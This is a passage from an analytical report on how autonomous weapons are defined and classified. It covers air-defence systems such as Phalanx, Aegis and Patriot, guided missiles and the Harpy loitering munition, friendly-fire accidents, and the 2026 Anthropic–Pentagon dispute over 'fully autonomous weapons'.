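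During the same round of talks, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it proposed separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have roughly the five characteristics, from "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as humans keep control and can suspend them. China thus kept the same threshold for prohibition but acknowledged that some weapons below it are autonomous.

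### Reasons for a high or a low threshold

A high threshold appeals to a government that wants to buy weapons a lower threshold would count as autonomous and still say truthfully that it owns none. A better reason for a high threshold is that a treaty drafted with roaming drones in mind could accidentally restrict close-in guns, which protect crews. The American directive handles this worry fairly well by classing the guns as autonomous and then exempting them, in a paragraph that anyone can read and criticise.

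Another respectable reason for a narrow definition is that governments working by consensus may only be able to agree to ban weapons that nobody wants. Such a ban would at least put a limit in writing, but it would not change anyone's behaviour, and governments that signed it could claim to have dealt with the problem.

The argument for a low threshold is that the legal difficulty begins as soon as no person has chosen the specific target, however simple the software. A definition by function also doesn't need rewriting when neural networks replace hand-written rules. But it puts a forty-year-old gun in the same category as a drone that hunts people, so knowing that a weapon is in the category gives little indication of how dangerous it is. Rules for the whole category must be weak or full of exceptions, and countries with large stocks of guided missiles may refuse to accept them. The ICRC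 therefore uses a broad definition but proposes banning only some of the weapons it covers. This works, though it moves the argument to the exceptions, where the interpretation of a phrase like "time-critical" can determine much of what is allowed.

States can also choose a low threshold for selfish reasons. If autonomous weapons have been in service since 1980 without disaster, a government can present the next one as nothing new. A low threshold is still more useful for counting, because a count based on China's five characteristics would stay at zero regardless of which weapons armies bought.

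### "Fully autonomous" in the 2026 dispute

The phrase "fully autonomous" does not appear in Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch defined it in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* as covering weapons with no human in the loop and weapons whose human supervisor has too little influence to matter. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen advised diplomats to focus less on "full" autonomy and more on how autonomy changes human control.

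The phrase "fully autonomous weapons" came up again in early 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, which its spokesperson described to Axios as "hard limits around fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance". Journalists explained the first limit in different ways. *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon* (Bellan, 2026) described these as weapons that "conduct strikes without human input", which could include Phalanx if switching the gun on does not count as input. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Pentagon Talks Snag on AI Surveillance, Weapons* (2026) described them as weapons that "can be deployed without a human involved", which would cover almost nothing, because a person launches even a Harpy.

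Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closest to a definition. In his statement of 26 February, he described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. This is narrower than the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, because it excludes weapons that a human supervises and can stop, such as a gun with a sailor standing by. Amodei considered partially autonomous weapons vital to defending democracy, but he did not say at what point a weapon becomes fully autonomous. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because of their unreliability, so his objection might lapse if the technology improves. *Anthropic refuses Pentagon’s new terms* quotes him as saying that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" today.

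The dispute was mainly about who would decide, though, rather than about the phrase. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied wanting to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, so the two sides' stated positions were close. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, thought the government, not individual firms, should have the final say over how it uses the technology. Michael's office is one of those that review autonomous weapons under the directive. A precise definition would have mattered more if the Pentagon had accepted the limit, because someone would then have had to apply it to a particular drone.

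According to the wording OpenAI published, the agreement it reached with the Pentagon at the end of February bars the use of the company's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Such a limit can therefore depend on a definition elsewhere. The directive, the main policy on the subject, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but has no general requirement of human control.

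People may say "fully autonomous" because "autonomous" alone is being used more loosely. In September 2026 the defence secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes its mission, which is to lead in "autonomous warfare" by building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". A drone that a pilot steers by radio until it hits a truck is unmanned, but it isn't an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive.

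## Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot: automatic air defence

The American directive exempts guns like Phalanx only if a crew supervises them. How closely a crew can do so depends on the weapon and its mode. Phalanx defends one ship at short range, while Aegis fires missiles that reach much farther. Patriot is the US Army's land-based system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles.

### How Phalanx picks a target

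In October 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-designed Styx missiles. Warships of the time had defences against piloted aircraft, but not against small missiles flying low over the water. General Dynamics responded by automating an army anti-aircraft gun, according to NavWeaps, a reference website on naval guns, and the US Navy put the first production models of the resulting system, Phalanx, on the carrier Coral Sea in 1980.

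An engagement begins when a sailor loads the gun, switches it on and sets it to automatic. The computer and two radars then go through these steps:

1. Search. One radar turns 90 times a minute and picks up an approaching object about ten nautical miles away. A missile flying at 900 km/h is then 74 seconds from the ship.
2. Evaluation. The computer records the object's position and course, called a track, and checks three things: whether the object is getting closer, whether it could hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum.
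3. Ranking. If several objects pass, the computer decides which to shoot first. It can handle up to six at a time.
4. Tracking. At about five miles, a little over half a minute from impact, the second radar locks onto the target.
5. Firing. The gun opens fire at about two miles, with less than 15 seconds left.
6. Correction. The second radar follows the missile and the stream of bullets together, and the computer shifts the aim until they meet. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting.
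7. Ceasing fire. The gun stops when the target vanishes from the radar, or when it changes speed and direction so abruptly that it must be breaking up. It then turns to the next target.

The usual ammunition is effective to about 1.5 km, a distance the missile covers in six seconds, and a full magazine lasts about 20 seconds at the highest rate of fire. In this mode the computer performs all the critical functions. The sailor has chosen when to switch the gun on, may have adjusted the speed limits, and can stop it if she acts in time.

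Phalanx does not use IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. A friendly jet flying fast toward the ship can therefore fit the same target profile as a missile, though it is hard to say how closely, because accounts of the second check differ. NavWeaps describes a test of whether the object could manoeuvre to hit the ship. Boulanin and Verbruggen, who cite NavWeaps, describe a test of whether it will hit the ship if it stays on its predicted path. An aircraft on course to pass a mile away would not meet Boulanin and Verbruggen's criterion but might meet the one in NavWeaps.

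A version that entered service in 1999 added an infrared camera so that the gun could also shoot at fast boats, helicopters and small aircraft. Operators can identify these targets on a screen before firing, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by the gun's manufacturer, RTX. The same gun can therefore have a human in the loop when it fires at a speedboat and on the loop when it fires at a missile.

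Crews have good reason to use automatic mode. On 17 March 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate Stark with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was in standby and never fired. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that guns of this kind normally run with a human on the loop because the guns are the last line of defence, but both researchers say public information on the rules is scarce.

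### Aegis and the captain's rules

Aegis gives its crew far more choice. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who writes about autonomous weapons, watched crews at the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia for *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018). They control the system through "doctrine statements", rules that use one of four settings to determine how much of an engagement the computer may carry out against a particular kind of object.

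| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects | Picks the target, works out the shot and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the shot | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Does more of the work | Must still act before a missile leaves |
| Auto-Special | Fires at whatever meets the set conditions | Sets the conditions, watches, and can stop it |

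A captain can apply different settings to different threats at the same time, for example Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles. Officers and senior sailors draft the statements months before a deployment. On arrival, they disable the weapons and test the statements against local traffic to see whether anything would trigger them. Only the captain may activate a statement, unless she has delegated that power in writing to the officer on watch.

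Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre, told Scharre that a ship is "never driving around with any kind of weapons doctrine activated" unless the crew expects a fight. He wanted people to make the decisions as far as possible, but said a watch of ten or twelve people could miss missiles arriving from several directions during a gun battle. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the Navy reserves the fully automatic setting for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

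Scharre timed simulated shots. A manual shot took less than a minute, Semi-Auto took less than half as long, and in Auto-Special the missiles launched within a few seconds. Even in Auto-Special, no missile could launch until an officer turned a key that connects the weapons to their power supply. The officer turned the key back after each shot. In the last demonstration, the crew destroyed their own missile in flight.

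Galluch said the aim was always "a conscious decision to fire a weapon". In Auto-Special, the captain makes this decision about a category, such as fast objects on a certain course, and the computer finds the objects that fit it. Under the Pentagon's 2023 wording, this makes the setting autonomous, because the captain has chosen a general class of target and not a specific group. But a ship can have Auto-Special active with the key turned off, and it isn't obvious that this should count as using an autonomous weapon.

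### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot has only two operating modes, as Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army's research laboratory, had by then worked on the system on and off for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator has few opportunities to influence what the computer does.

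An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders in a nuclear war would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many more aircraft could be mistaken for targets, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode.

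In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles despite the guidance, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to approve every step. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army against relying on the mode, but by his account his warnings had no effect. If crews had followed the guidance until the war, Patriot would appear from 1984 in a list of weapon types but only from 1991 in a list of autonomous uses.

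### From "automatic" to "autonomous"

Engineers labelled these settings with the older terms "automatic" and "auto", not "autonomous". Hawley's 1992 paper was called "The Human Side of Automation", but in 2017 he wrote that Patriot had been among the first tactical systems to use "what is now termed" lethal autonomy.

Press reports and sales brochures from around 1980 are hard to find, so the Navy's older texts are the best evidence of how Phalanx was described. An undated training text put online by Integrated Publishing calls it an "all-weather, automatic-controlled gun system". The rate of fire it gives, 3,000 rounds a minute, matches the 1980s versions. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an old fact file, says awkwardly that the system "automatically engages functions usually performed by separate, independent systems" and lists them, from search to cease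 fire. In 2004 the U.S. Navy still used "automatically" to describe how the gun detects, tracks and engages missiles and aircraft.

The newer fact file, the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), uses both words in one paragraph. It says Phalanx "automatically detects" threats and is the only deployed gun of its kind capable of "autonomously performing" everything from search to confirming the kill. The Navy seems to treat the words as synonyms. *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024), a brochure from General Dynamics, which makes the gun itself, praises the same functions as "completely autonomous". RTX calls the weapon a "computer-controlled, radar-guided gun". The older word is still in use, as in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the Navy in which Kunstmann (2025) describes "automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

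The Navy describes a larger role for people in Aegis. Scharre quotes a description of it as a "centralized, automated" system designed to cover everything "from detection to kill". More recently NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, said that "operators select a weapon system" while the computer calculates the timing and the point of interception. NAVSEA's description fits Semi-Auto better than Auto-Special.

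Researchers and campaigners now mostly use "autonomous", with various qualifications:

- Boulanin and Verbruggen write of "automatic air defence systems", but discuss them in a chapter section on existing "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" weapons, and they put both of those terms in quotation marks.
- The ICRC's present definition and the early autonomous weapons named by Kayser and Pletsch both include Phalanx.
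- Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, puts Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Harpy in a single list of systems "with autonomous functions".
- Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, calls Patriot and Aegis "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems". Robert Work was the Pentagon's deputy secretary until 2017.
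- Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy* has the strongest wording: "Fully autonomous modes exist on the Patriot and Aegis".

Work and the Armed Forces Journal describe the same modes, in which a crew watches and can intervene, but only Work includes the crew in the label. In *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, Watts and Bode (2021) found public information on the 28 systems they studied "vague and, at times, even contradictory". They attributed this partly to political sensitivity over the definition.

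### Accidents as a test of the labels

Most of the well-known accidents are not cases in which a machine chose the wrong target and fired, though one would expect them to be if "autonomous weapon" described what happens in combat.

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from a nearby airport that the Iranian air force also used. An Iranian fighter had left at about the same time, and the crew confused the two. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The captain believed it was a fighter coming to attack and ordered his crew to fire, killing all 290 people aboard the airliner.

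Neither Scharre nor Boulanin and Verbruggen say which setting Aegis was in, but a person identified the target, selected it and ordered the shot. The shooting therefore doesn't belong in a count of autonomous use under any of the main definitions. A list of accidents involving autonomous weapons would include it, though, if the compiler classified Aegis by what it can do. Scharre thinks more automation might have saved the airliner, since it was flying a commercial route with its transponder on and well-written doctrine statements "should not have fired". Work also blames overload among the commanders and suggests better software might have prevented the mistake.

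On 4 June 1996, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for gunners on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri. The radar on the ship's Phalanx gun locked onto the aircraft instead of the target, and the gun shot the plane down. Both crew members ejected safely. A review board found that the Phalanx was in manual control and that the gunnery officer had ordered it to fire before the A-6 was clear. Because a person decided to shoot, a careful count of autonomous use would exclude this accident too, even though it looks like the failure of an autonomous gun.

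Another Phalanx accident is a stronger case for inclusion in the count. On 25 February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the American battleship Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that decoys radar. The Phalanx on the frigate Jarrett, about three miles away, was in its automatic target-acquisition mode, mistook the chaff for a target and fired a burst. Four rounds hit the Missouri but hurt no one. The accident belongs in the count because the gun selected and attacked something that no person had chosen.

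In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the identification friend or foe (IFF) system failed to correct the mistake. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) explains that the battery was in semi-autonomous mode, so it could not fire without human approval. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training approved the shot. Scharre dates the shooting to 24 March, but Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* dates it to 22 March, so someone merging lists of incidents could easily record it twice.

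Commanders then told units to keep their launchers on standby, to allow a second look before any shot, but left the batteries in automatic mode. On 2 April, interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare, but in automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire. A missile flew toward the false target and switched on its seeker, which Hawley believes then found an American F/A-18. The pilot died.

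The Pentagon's definition would make the Tornado shooting semi-autonomous and the F/A-18 shooting autonomous under human supervision. Only the second would be counted, though its classification is also arguable, because a human gave the order that set off the launch, even if he misunderstood it. An Army board also thought he could have aborted the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand, which Hawley considered unfair.

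The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called Patriot's friendly fire rate, 2 of 11 engagements (18 percent), unacceptable. Hawley says ballistic missile attacks require more automation than the semi-automatic mode provides, so crews probably fought several of the other nine engagements in automatic mode. Those would also be uses of an autonomous weapon, but a count built from accident reports would miss them because they went well.

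Later writers changed the label for these shootings as well. In its 2005 review, the Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said the Army had trained operators to trust the software. SpaceNews, reporting on the review, wrote that the missile systems had been given "too much autonomy". A Brookings article about errors from military AI includes the Tornado case, although Patriot's automatic logic came from a system of the early 1970s. This is the opposite of the AI effect, since an old technique came to be called "AI" long after it went into service.

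### Whether air defence is a different kind of thing

The case for treating these weapons separately is that they attack objects, in a limited place, for short periods, with a crew close by. Scharre suggests comparing weapons by how much damage a failing one could do before somebody stops it. Patriot's crews halted it after each mistake, and an Aegis officer can cut the power to the missiles. In the U.S. Army interview *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he rejected the argument that Aegis has already made unsupervised weapons ordinary. He said Aegis would be comparable if the crew set Auto-Special, pointed the ship at enemy territory and got off.

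The difference is real, but some of these limits are looser than they sound. Phalanx's makers advertise it against helicopters, small aircraft and speedboats, which usually have people in them. The limit on place is tight for Phalanx, whose gun reaches 1.5 km, but much looser for the Russian S-400, another automatic air defence system in Boulanin and Verbruggen's study. The S-400 can reportedly engage more than 36 targets at once at up to 250 km. The US Navy has also reused Phalanx's sensors and mounting for SeaRAM, which fires missiles that reach farther than the gun.

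In 2005 the US Army sent a land version of Phalanx, called C-RAM, to Iraq to protect bases in and around Baghdad, where the gun threatens many more bystanders than it does at sea. By 2008 there were more than 30 of them in the region, and a Raytheon spokesman credited them with defeating 105 attacks.

For C-RAM, the land-based version of Phalanx, the Army used ammunition that destroys itself in the air, so that live rounds would not fall on friendly areas. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that C-RAM can engage only incoming projectiles, while the ship's gun can also attack boats, and they attribute the difference mainly to the higher risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. According to *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, C-RAM can destroy targets without supervision, but doctrine requires a human to authorise each engagement. The move to land therefore weakens the case for treating air defence separately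 less than critics might expect. But it shows that the limits come more from rules and settings that an army chooses, and can change, than from the machine.

A general whose troops had been through the 2003 shootings asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley is mostly pessimistic, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. He thinks it is unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. In his experience, commanders say the requirement for human control is met when there is "a warm body at the system's control station". He regards a weapon with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in practice.

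Scharre found no accident like the Vincennes shootdown in the nearly thirty years that followed, although Aegis ships were constantly deployed around the world. The captain who activates Auto-Special has usually spent many years on such ships, helped to decide the conditions for firing, and had them tested on the spot. Patriot's operators in 2003, by contrast, were using rules that engineers had written years earlier. The Army has since begun teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley doubts that it would pay for training like the Navy's.

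Every official definition that counts supervised weapons puts the two weapons in the same category, but the quality of their supervision differed greatly because of training, rank and habit. A list of weapon types cannot record these factors.

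## Fire-and-forget missiles and Harpy: who picks the target

After launch, a fire-and-forget missile guides itself to its target without supervision or help, and in most cases nobody can call it back. American policy classes it as semi-autonomous because a person is supposed to have chosen its target before launch. Harpy, an Israeli weapon that hunts for radars, also gets no help after launch, but it counts as autonomous because nobody has chosen the particular radar it attacks.

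The two kinds of weapon can be very similar inside. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, acknowledge that the sensor and software of a weapon that searches for hours may be no more sophisticated than those of an ordinary homing missile. In their view the technical difference is mainly how long the weapon flies and how much ground it covers. It therefore makes sense to put all these weapons on one scale, with three measures:

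- the time between launch and strike;
- the area the weapon can search;
- the breadth of its target profile, meaning how many kinds of object would set it off.

If a missile searches a small area, responds only to tanks and strikes within seconds, the person who fired it has more or less picked the target. A longer flight, a larger search area or a broader target profile leaves more of the choice to the weapon.

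### The homing torpedoes of 1943

The oldest weapons on the scale are torpedoes. Work gives May 1943 as the combat debut of the American Mk-24 "Fido", which aircraft dropped on German submarines. It had hydrophones (underwater microphones) around its middle and steered toward the submarine's noise. Later that year German submarines began firing the Zaunkönig, or Wren, at convoy escorts. The Wren ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two hydrophones and turned toward the sound of a propeller.

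A Wren had a range of about 5.7 km and a speed of 24 knots, so it could only hit something within eight minutes of launch. But its target profile covered any loud propeller, including that of the submarine that had fired it, so German crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after a shot. The Allies began towing noisemakers behind their ships, and the torpedoes often homed in on those instead.

Scharre and Horowitz think the Wren worked much like a rock or an arrow. A captain found a ship, aimed at it and let the hydrophones correct his aim. He would not have wasted a torpedo by firing it into an empty ocean in the hope that a ship would come along. Fido fits this account a little less well. Airmen saw a submarine dive and dropped the torpedo there, but Fido still had to search for the submarine, circling and listening until it heard something loud enough. To protect Allied ships, its designers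 made it go back to circling if it climbed too near the surface.

### Locking on before and after launch

A seeker "locks on" when it singles out one signal and begins to follow it. With lock-on before launch, the seeker does this while the missile is still attached to the aircraft, so the crew can check what it is following before they fire. With lock-on after launch, the missile flies to the target's expected position, switches on its seeker and homes in on something that fits its target profile. A missile has to lock on after launch when the target is too far away for its seeker to detect beforehand.

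Longbow Hellfire, an American anti-tank missile with its own small radar, can lock onto a moving or nearby tank before it leaves the helicopter. For a stationary tank farther away, the helicopter gives the missile a position, and the missile finds the tank when it gets there. The missile covers its range of about 8 km in roughly half a minute. A tank driving at 40 km/h moves about 330 metres in that time, so it must still be within an area of about a third of a square kilometre. Unless the tank is in a column, the crew can be fairly sure which vehicle the missile will hit.

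A fighter flying at 900 km/h can travel 15 km in a minute, so AMRAAM, the standard American radar-guided missile for shooting down aircraft, can receive updates from the aircraft that launched it before its own radar takes over. Scharre and Horowitz describe how a pilot uses such a missile against an aircraft too far away to see. A computer reports a possible target, and the pilot judges from its height, speed and radio identification whether to attack. If the missile locks on after launch, it may have no data that distinguish this aircraft from others. It flies to a point, switches on its seeker and searches for anything that fits its parameters. The pilot has to time and aim the shot so that only the intended aircraft will be in the seeker's view.

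Lipton (2023), reporting for the New York Times, quotes Scharre comparing homing munitions to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect". Scharre called this "limited autonomy". The comparison is apt, partly because a homing munition, like a police dog, can attack the wrong target.

A person can also choose a group of targets and let the weapon choose among them. The CBU-105 bomb, which the US Air Force used in Iraq in 2003, scatters 40 small munitions over an area of up to 1,500 by 500 feet, or about seven hectares. Each munition uses laser and infrared sensors to look for an armoured vehicle to attack. The Pentagon considers the bomb semi-autonomous because a person selects the group of vehicles. The bomb would be hard to use without selecting a group first, since its munitions fall within moments and cannot wait for a vehicle to arrive.

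Boulanin and Verbruggen left guided munitions out of their dataset of autonomous weapons, partly because there are so many and partly because people assign the targets in advance. They also warn that missile engineers use "autonomous" in a weaker sense than diplomats do. To an engineer, the word may mean only that the missile finds its pre-assigned target by itself. A count of "autonomous" weapons based on missile brochures would therefore include many that the American directive calls semi-autonomous.

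They found a few exceptions, of which only Brimstone, a British missile for attacking armoured vehicles, was in service in 2017. Its operator can assign it an area and a type of target instead of a particular vehicle, but first has to judge whether there are civilians or friendly troops in the area. The missile then searches with its radar and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. Several Brimstones fired together can coordinate so that they don't all hit the same vehicle. The researchers write that in this mode the missile functions very much like a loitering weapon.

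The first version of Brimstone, which the Royal Air Force introduced in 2005, had only the radar seeker, which could pick its own target. British rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to control the attack, so for several years crews could not use the missile there. The air force then added a second seeker that follows a laser spot somebody holds on the target. With this Dual-Mode Brimstone, crews could either guide the missile or let it search. A list of weapon types would have included Brimstone throughout, but a list of uses in Afghanistan would have had no Brimstone entries until crews had the laser, and a person chose the target in those later shots.

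### Missiles that search for ships

In the early 1980s the US Navy fielded a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile for sinking ships at long range. According to Work, a crew fired it along a bearing toward an enemy ship, with an estimate of the distance. If the missile found nothing at the end of its flight, it used radar to search everywhere the ship could have gone since launch.

That can be a large area. The missile took half an hour to cover its range of around 450 km, and in that time a warship at 30 knots can travel 28 km in any direction. The ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 km², roughly the size of Luxembourg. The circle could also contain other ships that the commander might not know about. The Navy never used the missile in combat and retired it in the 1990s.

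Work classes this missile as autonomous, and Scharre and Horowitz list it among weapons that choose their own targets with nobody in or on the loop. Yet Work also says that the crew fired it at a particular enemy ship. If choosing a ship before launch were enough to make a weapon semi-autonomous, this missile would be semi-autonomous. The classification makes sense only if a semi-autonomous weapon must also be likely to hit the ship that the crew chose.

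The Pentagon classed a later missile, the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), differently. It entered American service in 2018 and has a published range of more than 200 nautical miles, or at least 25 minutes of flight. Before it entered service, the physicist Mark Gubrud, a critic of autonomous weapons, described a promotional video from its maker, Lockheed Martin, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Gubrud 2015). In the video, the missile steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies one ship among several and plans its final approach without contact with a person. Gubrud asked Pentagon officials in 2013 whether this made it an autonomous weapon, and they did not answer. John Markoff of the New York Times later obtained confirmation that the Pentagon considered it semi-autonomous.

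The third measure, the breadth of the profile, is the best defence of the different labels. The old Tomahawk looked for any ship, while LRASM, if it works as advertised, looks for the specific ship it was sent to sink. Both missiles could search the same 2,400 km², but LRASM would be much more likely to attack the ship the commander chose. A missile with more sophisticated software can therefore be *less* autonomous under the American definition, because the software carries out a decision that a person has already made.

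Norway's Naval Strike Missile uses the same idea. Its operators turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and three-dimensional heat models, and the missile compares these with what its infrared seeker detects to identify the class of ship. Kongsberg, which makes the missile, estimates that the probability of an inadvertent attack on a civilian ship is close to zero, but this probably depends a good deal on the surroundings.

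The number of other ships matters even when recognition is good. Suppose, for illustration, that a missile mistakes one in every hundred wrong ships for its target. The risk that it attacks a wrong ship is 1 percent if it passes one on the way, and about 26 percent if it passes 30. A narrow target profile can make up for a large search area only up to a point.

The US Air Force and its partners spent years on a small missile called LOCAAS (Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System), which combined a long search with a fairly broad target profile. It was meant to find missile launchers that moved after every shot. Work describes how it could fly 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles (160 km²) and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they worried that it would hit the wrong things, especially if the search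 area or time grew. A data link would have let a person check its targets, but would also have made the missile more expensive and easier to disrupt.

### How Harpy works

Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), grew out of Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon, in which Israeli forces used decoy drones and radar-seeking missiles very successfully against air defences. It is a propeller-driven delta wing a bit over two metres long and carries a 32 kg warhead.

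The American HARM missile flies toward a radar's signal, so a crew that sees it coming can try to avoid it by shutting the radar down. Scharre and Horowitz calculate that a HARM, with a range of 90 km and a speed above 1,200 km/h, is in the air for about four and a half minutes, which leaves no time to wait for the radar to come back on. In one tactic, pilots fire it toward a site before the radar starts transmitting, but they have to guess the timing quite well. Harpy solves this problem by staying in the air longer. With a range of 500 km at 185 km/h, it can fly for at least 2.7 hours.

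Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* gives the fullest account of an attack:

1. The crew plans the mission in a ground station and programs each Harpy with a route and a patrol area. They test its seeker with a device that imitates a radar.
2. A rocket launches it from a sealed box on a truck. Each truck carries 18, and a battery of three trucks can launch 54.
3. It flies to the patrol area and circles there, listening for radar signals.
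4. When it detects one, it compares the signal with a library of hostile radars and ranks the threat.
5. If the signal matches, it turns into a nearly vertical dive toward the source and explodes just above it, which does the most damage to the antenna.
6. If the radar goes off during the dive, Harpy can pull out and resume circling.
7. If it finds no target at all, it destroys itself over an area chosen beforehand.

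A newer version, Harpy NG, can carry several programmed scenarios and will attack a second kind of target if it can't find the preferred one. IAI advertises on its current product page that crews can launch Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location". A crew that launches it without knowing where the radars are, or whether there are any, cannot have selected one.

Flight International reported that Harpy could loiter for two hours about 400 km from its launcher, while *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) cites IAI for a range of 200 km and an endurance of nine hours. These figures probably describe different versions. Even in two hours of loitering at 185 km/h, Harpy would fly 370 km. Assuming its seeker could detect radars up to 10 km away on either side, it would sweep as much as 7,400 km², though the crew can confine it to a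 much smaller area.

| Weapon | Launch to strike | Area searched | What fits the profile | Usual American label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren torpedo | Up to 8 minutes | A few km around the aimed-at ship | Loud propellers | Semi-autonomous |
| Longbow Hellfire | About 30 seconds | Under 1 km² | Vehicles | Semi-autonomous |
| HARM | Up to 4.5 minutes | Around a known or expected radar | Radar signals | Semi-autonomous |
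| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | About 30 minutes | About 2,400 km² | Ships | Autonomous |
| LRASM | 25 minutes or more | Not published | The intended ship | Semi-autonomous |
| Harpy | Hours | Possibly thousands of km² | Radars in its library | Autonomous |

HARM and Harpy have almost the same profile but different labels, so they show most clearly how much time and area matter. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* pointed out that the radar a pilot fires at might be on top of a school or a hospital, and the missile could not detect this. Harpy has the same limitation. But a pilot firing HARM has at least a rough idea of where the radar is and can look at a map first, while Harpy's crew has to know that the whole patrol area will be free of radars in such places for as long as the weapon is flying.

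### What people have called Harpy

The trade press first treated Harpy mainly as an aircraft. Flight International called it an "anti-radiation unmanned air vehicle" in its report on South Korea, which had bought 100 of them in 1997 for about $50 million. Another of its reports called Harpy an anti-radar attack unmanned air vehicle, and Aviation Week's *IAI Offers Upgrade* called it a "lethal unmanned aerial vehicle". Descriptions by the buyers themselves are harder to find.

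Cole (2000), in *Warplanes*, also called Harpy an "unmanned aerial attack vehicle", but then described it as fire-and-forget and added a third label, "cruise missile". According to Cole, the US Air Force had wanted Harpy for the 1999 war over Kosovo but could not have it, because its range and warhead technically made it a cruise missile under a treaty with the Soviet Union. Cole dates the treaty to the early 1980s, but it was presumably the 1987 agreement that banned American ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. If the story is right, the Air Force could not have Harpy because it counted as a cruise missile, a label that depended on how far it flew and not on how it chose targets.

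In the mid-2000s, Defense Update used "loitering attack weapon", "killer drone" and "fire and forget weapon" on the same page. It also used "autonomously", but to describe how Harpy flies to its patrol area. Around that time, the United States had a serious dispute with Israel over IAI's work on Harpy weapons it had sold to China. According to Defense Update, the Pentagon complained that Israel was helping China modernise its arsenal, and did not mention Harpy's ability to choose its own targets.

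After the Pentagon published its directive in 2012, analysts began to discuss Harpy mainly as an example of autonomy. Scharre and Horowitz called it the only operational loitering munition they could find, and objected to grouping it with drones because it is "essentially a wide-area loitering cruise missile". Two years later, Boulanin and Verbruggen counted four operational weapons that could find and attack targets by themselves after launch, all Israeli and three of them from the Harpy family. CEPA, a Washington think tank, took a stricter view of autonomy. It included loitering munitions among systems that keep humans in or on the loop, and found no evidence of "self-learning" fully autonomous weapons in combat.

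In its brochure *HARPY* (2025), IAI describes Harpy as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and, a few lines later, as "Fire and Forget". An American sales page, Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, has a heading for "Autonomous Targeting". IAI also claims more than 40 years of operational experience in the brochure, which would put Harpy in service by 1985. Boulanin and Verbruggen date the first weapons of this kind to the late 1980s and early 1990s, so a historical count could be off by several years even without any disagreement over definitions.

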